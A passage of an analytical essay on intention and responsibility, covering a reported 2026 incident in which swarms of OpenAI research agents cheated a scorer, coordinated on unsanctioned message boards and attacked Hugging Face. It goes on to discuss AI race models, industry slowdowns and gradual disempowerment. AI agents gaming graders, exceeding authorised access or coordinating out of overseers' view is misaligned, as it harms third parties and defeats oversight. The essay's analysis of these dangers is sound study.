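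### Who intended what

No person chose the attack, which OpenAI described as "dangerous actions that no human directed" (quoted in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*). OpenAI's staff wanted to measure how well their models could hack. That aim explains why thousands of agents were trying to break into software that week, but not why any of them broke into Hugging Face.

Whether anyone at OpenAI should have foreseen such an attack is a separate question from whether anyone intended it. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company found that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. In early July it paused some tests to deal with one security problem and then restarted them. This looks like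 what Merton called error, a misjudgement of the situation. It does not support the idea that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack or accepted it for the sake of another goal.

Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined how OpenAI graded the test. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reports that they found an agent got the same failing grade whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one of the reasons agents cheated instead of reporting that they were stuck. The grading is a fact about the rules, like the order in which a bank pays its depositors, and it can matter only to an agent that already wants to pass.

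The agents' aims and beliefs explain why they chose Hugging Face and why they kept going once they were inside. Hundreds of agents were trying to get further into Hugging Face's systems and knew that the others were too, whereas ordinary depositors in a bank run are not trying to close the bank. The agents divided the work into what they called "lanes" and adjusted their plans to one another. Within the smaller teams, this comes close to Bratman's shared intention. Aims and plans overlapped more loosely across all 700 agents, but unlike a seller in a market crash, an agent asked what it was doing could have answered for the group, "We are attacking Hugging Face".

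Nobody planned the organisation that made the attack possible. Its conventions emerged much as money does in Menger's account. On 10 July an agent found the main list of messages too long, so it made its own inbox and asked others to use it. Another agent had tried this five hours earlier, but nobody had written to its inbox. This time other agents saw that inboxes were useful and copied the idea, although the agent they copied had only wanted to find its own messages. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) notes a similar finding in OpenAI's own report, that unauthorised communication "usually" began when agents stored notes outside their own memory without meaning to contact anyone. The July board differed in that its first message was a request for help.

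Once the organisation existed, some agents ran parts of it on purpose. PHASEONE's assignments, for example, were as deliberate as any manager's. Nozick's ruling class develops in the same way, since people form the group without planning to and the group can then make plans.

### Grinbaum's Board

Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, thinks that more than coordination took place. Some agents made up markers such as HOLD and VETO for convenience, and others copied them. Agents that arrived later found the markers already in use and treated them as reasons to act or not to act. He calls this loop "self-transcendence", meaning that an order individuals produce among themselves comes to act on them as if from outside. He calls what the agents were obeying "the Board", as distinct from the message board on which they wrote. The Board outlasted particular agents, and no single coordinator controlled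 it.

He describes the Board as "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". He does not claim that it was a group agent. It had no stable membership, no single decision procedure and no way for anyone to hold it responsible. It constrained those who formed it much as a queue constrains the people in it.

Grinbaum's favourite example is an agent called KAM1196A, which had promised to run a risky test and then tried to put it off. Its reasoning includes the sentence "We should obey collective", and after another agent reminded it of its promise, it wrote "We'll honor". This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Wijk and colleagues pieced the reminder together from two fragments after they had left OpenAI and could not confirm that the agent ran the test.

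In a better example, a file that belonged to one agent by the group's convention disappeared, and its owner did not answer. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to replace the file. It looked for a precedent, announced a countdown, and replaced the file only when nobody objected. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate for taking over and held off making changes of its own. An agent that cared only about the file would have replaced it at once. But the conventions did not always restrain the agents. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and took their silence as permission.

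So Grinbaum seems right that the conventions became reasons for the agents, but that doesn't mean we need the Board as well as the agents to explain what they did. The teammate waited because it believed the others expected it to, which is one agent's belief about other agents. Grinbaum could accept this, since he says that the Board need not be anything more than its members. A large number of agents also wanted whatever the Board can be said to have wanted. The record contains nothing like the three judges' verdict, which the court reached although most of its members disagreed with it.

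In the second half of his argument, he says that reporters needed a short account because nobody can read over a thousand very long transcripts, and that a short account has to be about somebody. Within days, newspapers and websites were writing about a "swarm", a "hive mind" and a "hierarchical quasi-government". The headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* describes the swarm as doing whatever it took to achieve "its goal", and Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* goes further and describes the attacker as a single "autonomous AI agent". These reports turned many agents with different reasons into one character that wanted things and made decisions.

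Grinbaum compares this with an ancient Jewish story in which two hundred angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon to carry out a forbidden plan together, because their leader fears that the others will back out and leave him to be punished alone. The oath turns the crowd into a group in a single moment. The agents' records contain no such moment, but he expects people to pick one anyway. The first request for help would be an obvious choice, even though some agents had already been using a different message board for about five hours. He also warns that once people blame "the swarm," they may look less closely at those who built and supervised the agents.

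That warning is fair, but the newspapers' shorthand is less misleading here than it is for a market. "The market panicked" gives a reason that the market did not have, but "the swarm wanted to know how the scorer worked" is roughly true, because 97 of the 100 sampled agents did. The shorthand is wrong when it implies that somebody considered the attack and decided on it for all the agents.

### One aim, many copies

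A simpler explanation would leave out the Board. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to that model. The copies had the same weights, had the same kind of task and drew on the same paper, so it is not surprising that they made the same mistake about the scorer, which was closer to one error than to 1,200 independent ones. Shared weights may also explain why agents immediately understood one another's cryptic messages, and why two of them independently invented the inbox.

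The copies shared an aim only in the way that depositors in a bank run do, since each was trying to pass its own task. They were allies because a general way of fooling the scorer would have helped them all, whereas cash that one depositor withdraws is no longer available to the rest.

The fact that the agents were copies of the same model also doesn't explain the timing. They had the same weights on 10 July as on the 11th, yet the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent within hours, after one agent found a way in and others heard about it. To explain why one copy gave orders while another risked its run to carry them out, we also need to know what each had read on the board. Their being copies accounts well for their readiness to join and their common mistake, but Grinbaum's account better explains what they did to one another afterwards.

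*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that finding the board does not explain how the agents first converged on it. Wijk and colleagues could not settle this, because OpenAI had withdrawn the research model and the investigation did not cover its training. Later experiments provide some evidence. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (November 2026), agents that could not finish their tasks asked for help on a message board that nobody had assigned to them. A single line in their configuration listing the board was enough to prompt this. The experiment reproduced only the first step of the incident, and no rule prohibited the agents from sending messages.

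Another reproduction, *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), added a sentence telling agents that they had been trained to collaborate with others when this was helpful. The agents then contacted other agents much more often. The result is crude, as the paper admits, since telling a model about its training is not the same as training it. But an OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases. If that training carried over to the message board, OpenAI intended its agents to cooperate but did not intend them to cooperate in this attack, just as the man in Anscombe's example intended to write with the pen but did not intend to use Smith's pen.

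## AI developers and a pace of development that many of them call too fast

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected its agents to attack Hugging Face. But leaders of AI companies do expect trouble from the industry's pace, and several said so publicly in 2026 while continuing to build. In this they resemble the herders, who know before they add a cow that the pasture will suffer. Whether the companies are in the herders' position depends on what each wants and what each would do if the others slowed down.

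### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

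Suppose that *µ* is 2, *e* is 1, and no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If there are two teams and both take full precautions, each has an even chance of winning and expects 0.5. A team that cuts its safety to 0.9 raises its chance of winning to about 0.549, but now expects only 0.549 × 0.9 ≈ 0.494, so it does better to stay careful. With five teams, each expects 0.2 if all take full precautions. The same cut raises a team's chance of winning to 0.25, and it expects

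0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225.

So it makes the cut, and so do the others. A cut in safety adds about as much to a team's chance of winning whether it has one rival or four. But a team with four rivals will probably lose anyway, so it is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. With *n* teams, the cuts stop at

*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

or at full safety if this number is above 1. For five teams *s* is 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60 per cent of the time. Each team then expects 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, less than half of what full precautions would have given it. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which no team wants the disaster and every team can foresee the risk.

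If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can afford only as much safety as it has lead. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.6 and the runner-up's is 1.2. The leader sets *s* at 0.4, because the runner-up could then catch up only by taking no precautions at all, which would make winning worthless. With more teams, the gap between the best two is usually smaller. These are the chances of disaster for the same values of *µ* and *e*:

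| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that knowledge makes the race more dangerous, though they found exceptions. For example, when enmity and the importance of capability are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. With five ignorant teams, reducing *e* from 1 to 0.5 lowers it from 60 to 20 per cent.

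### What happened in 2026

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

In July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,171 signatures. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace deliberately, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

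After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September, stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It later said that the pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

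On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement), and a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face but more capable could cause catastrophic damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Of these measures, Anthropic committed itself only to the outside evaluators.

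*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, also disagreed with Amodei, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Later that month, several companies signed a voluntary White House accord that Amodei says advocates steps similar to his evaluators.

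On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for a law on pacing AI development. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model for research on more capable ones, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. OpenAI responded the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Google, meanwhile, had released four new models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

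### An equilibrium that nobody wants

If the pace is an equilibrium that nobody wants, each developer would slow down if the others did, but none gains by slowing down alone. The employees described their companies' position in almost these words, and Anthropic's change of policy in February fits the description too. OpenAI's wish for shared standards, which Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes, also fits, because OpenAI argues that the more cautious developers would be at a disadvantage without them.

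Like the herders, the developers would need an enforceable agreement, but theirs might be illegal. Rivals who agree to release new products more slowly could be accused of forming a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. To slow down together, the developers would have to form the joint intention that courts look for in price-fixing cases.

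OpenAI and Anthropic did slow down alone, which a herder in a strict prisoner's dilemma would never do. Their pauses were limited, though, and Anthropic's smaller research projects continued during the delay and will make up for part of it. Still, six weeks is not trivial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei estimates according to Freedom Bunker. The pauses suggest that these companies care somewhat about safety for its own sake and will give up part of a lead for it, but not the whole lead.

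The developers might also be in a different game that has more than one equilibrium. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models Amodei's proposal with two firms that can race or pause while safety research catches up. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, so the firms could end up racing simply because each expects the other to. Faster safety research favours pacing, but in one version of the model racing remains an equilibrium even when safety can advance almost as fast as capabilities.

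OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that ignorance would be a good thing. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The models probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use what they learn about rivals only to decide how far to cut their precautions. Companies that compete for years can watch whether a rival is keeping to a slower pace and speed up if it is not, much as pricing programs punish a price cut. Evaluators inside each company would help with this monitoring.

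### A pace that some of them choose

Some of those involved do want the present pace. Nvidia would probably be disappointed if all the developers slowed down, because it would sell fewer chips, just as Moltke would probably have been disappointed by a settlement in 1914. Trump and Zuckerberg reject the idea that a general slowdown is needed, and have not said that they would slow down if others did.

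Even the companies that complain about the pace do not want to stop. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because of the benefits he expects. In their statement of 30 November, OpenAI's leaders call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and credit competition with driving progress. So these companies object only to part of the speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the forces that favour racing into impatience, the harm that falls on others, and the contest between firms. A developer without rivals could still be impatient, so an agreement between rivals would not remove all of the speed.

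Some critics doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that the company is winning the race and was about to sell shares to the public. Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay and that the company kept releasing products on schedule, including two new models ten days before the share sale.

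Davidson's problem arises again here, because Anthropic has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to call for rules, and both fit what it has done. The test of disappointment does not help, since a law that slowed everyone equally would suit both a worried company and one that wanted to protect its lead. Evidence of what the company was willing to lose is more useful. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in October, in the prospectus for its share sale, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Companies can face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so even the sceptical blogger at Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something. Like mobilising an army, this is more credible than words alone, though it does not reveal the motive.

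Amodei also concedes that Anthropic contributes to the pace. His strategy is a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and pressures others to adopt them. The strategy works better if the company is in the lead, but, he writes, "being ahead also accelerates the field". This acceleration is a side effect by Ward and colleagues' test, since Anthropic would presumably still want to lead if the field were certain to accelerate anyway, though the company has foreseen the effect for years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the strategy induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that this is a bad bargain if those practices are still inadequate.

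Amodei and OpenAI, then, seem to accept the pace as a risk for the sake of something else, somewhat as Bethmann, in Jarausch's account, accepted the risk of a continental war. They would prefer to go somewhat more slowly together, but they would rather race than lose. Nvidia's interests and the American government's stated policy favour speed, whatever the developers would prefer.

### How talk of a race could cause one

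People may also race because others keep telling them that they are in a race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, made this kind of argument in 2025 about the supposed race between the United States and China. The mechanism would be the same as in a run on a sound bank, where a shared expectation of failure causes the bank to fail.

An example shows when this could happen. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game in which two developers each choose to be always safe or always unsafe. If unsafe development has a 70 per cent chance of ruining the developer that tries it, the average payoffs to a developer are:

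| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Developer is unsafe | 36.5 | 20.4 |

A developer does best by copying its rival. If it does not know what the rival will do, it should develop safely only if it thinks the rival is more than about 40 per cent likely to do the same. A speech that lowers this estimate from 50 to 30 per cent could therefore start a race between two developers that would both have preferred to develop safely.

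But talk can have this effect only if the chance of ruin is between about 52 and 92 per cent. Below that range, a developer does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, and above it, by being safe. So someone who blames the talk has to assume that the danger to the developers themselves falls within this range, and that they believe it does.

Talk of an AI race is common. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic wrote of America's "tools for AI dominance" and warned against letting Chinese companies catch up. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* criticises the scenario "AI 2027", in which people believe they must keep developing more capable AI or lose catastrophically to China. It is much harder to show that such talk has changed the pace of development. Companies can see their rivals' products and sales, so they would probably feel pressure to hurry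 even if nobody used the word "race".

Talk of a race can also have the opposite effect. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described the competitive pressure to ask for a way out of it. One of them, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that developers may need to coordinate. In the game above, if two developers each learn that the other would prefer to be safe, both have a reason to be safe.

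Talk about rivals probably matters most when people know little about them. An American company can easily find out what another has released, but it has to guess at the Chinese government's plans. Amodei's fear that an authoritarian state will develop powerful AI first is one of his main reasons for rejecting a pause. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to weaken this objection. If he is right, an exaggerated belief about China is making the race faster than it needs to be.

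### Processes that outlast their participants

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that a process could lead to human extinction without any one person or AI system being the main cause. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he illustrates the idea with a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is "agent-agnostic" because it does not matter much who is at the front. Critch adds that it can be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one member.

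His main example is a story about an economy he calls the Production Web. Companies adopt software that manages their staff, and those without it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, and people benefit at first from cheap goods. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and oxygen. In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate themselves, whereas in the first the companies stopped using them. All three versions end the same way because competition rewards whoever produces faster.

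Critch offers two explanations of such an ending, which he regards as compatible. One is that many agents each played a part, and the other is that competitive pressure gradually excluded people from control. The first suggests making sure that each agent cares about human survival, while the second suggests reducing the pressure. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert), who commented on Critch's draft, suggests that roles, such as producer and consumer, explain such outcomes better than particular firms do. This is close to program explanation, in which a structure makes it nearly certain that some agents or other will bring the result about.

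One objection is that a company could be fully automated and efficient, take part in all this trade, and still serve its shareholders. If every company did that, it is unclear when people would lose out. The objection has force, but it assumes that companies faithful to their owners can produce as cheaply as those that are not. If being faithful raises a company's costs, competition may eliminate such companies. Faithful companies could also ruin something their owners share, as the herders do, because each owner gains from his own company's pollution but suffers from everyone's. The owners would then need governments to make rules, which governments in Critch's story can no longer do.

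Another weakness is that Critch wrote all three versions himself. Their shared ending shows that he can imagine several routes to one outcome, but not that a real economy would get there by whichever route was open. To show that, we would need real cases where somebody dropped out and the process continued.

Critch counts the race to the bottom on AI safety as a process of this kind. In a small test of this in 2026, Google kept releasing models while Anthropic delayed its own, as he would expect. But there are only a few leading developers, and replacing them would take time. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are usually no more than six to twelve months behind. If so, a halt by every American company might delay the most capable systems by up to a year or so, or longer if the Chinese companies rely on American work. That delay may make little difference over many years, but it matters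 if safety researchers need the time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without a sudden advance in AI or openly hostile AI systems. Today a government needs people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives it a reason to keep them reasonably content even when they cannot vote it out. A government that drew its revenue from automated companies and relied on automated police would have less reason to keep them content. Similarly, a company whose workers and customers were mostly machines would have less reason to care what people want.

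Every step can have an ordinary intentional explanation. A manager replaces a clerk with a program because it is cheaper, and an official lets a program assess benefit claims because it is quicker. Neither is trying to reduce human influence, and each reduces it so little that asking them to consider the effect would be odd. The companies' leaders in 2026, by contrast, at least discuss the outcome with one another.

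*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their power. That assumption does need defending, because people who lose their jobs and their say in government may strike, riot or elect politicians who ban the technology. They are most able to do this early on, when companies and states still depend on them. A government that feared unrest might also slow automation to protect itself.

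Another objection is that people could ask their AI systems for help. If a user wants to keep her influence, a system that does what she wants could warn her when she is at risk of losing it and advise her how to keep it. But a warning may not be enough, for the same reason that the herders' table did not save their pasture. A firm that knows automation is weakening everyone's position may still automate, because if it alone held back, it would lose customers and change almost nothing. AI advisers would help more if they could also arrange agreements among thousands of firms and check that each firm kept them.

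Kulveit and his co-authors do not claim that disempowerment is inevitable. They call for measurement, regulation and international coordination, all of which require people to notice the trend while they still have enough influence to change it. The few identifiable companies racing to develop AI could reverse their decisions next month, but gradual disempowerment may never involve a comparable decision to reverse. This makes it more important to measure how much companies and governments still depend on people.
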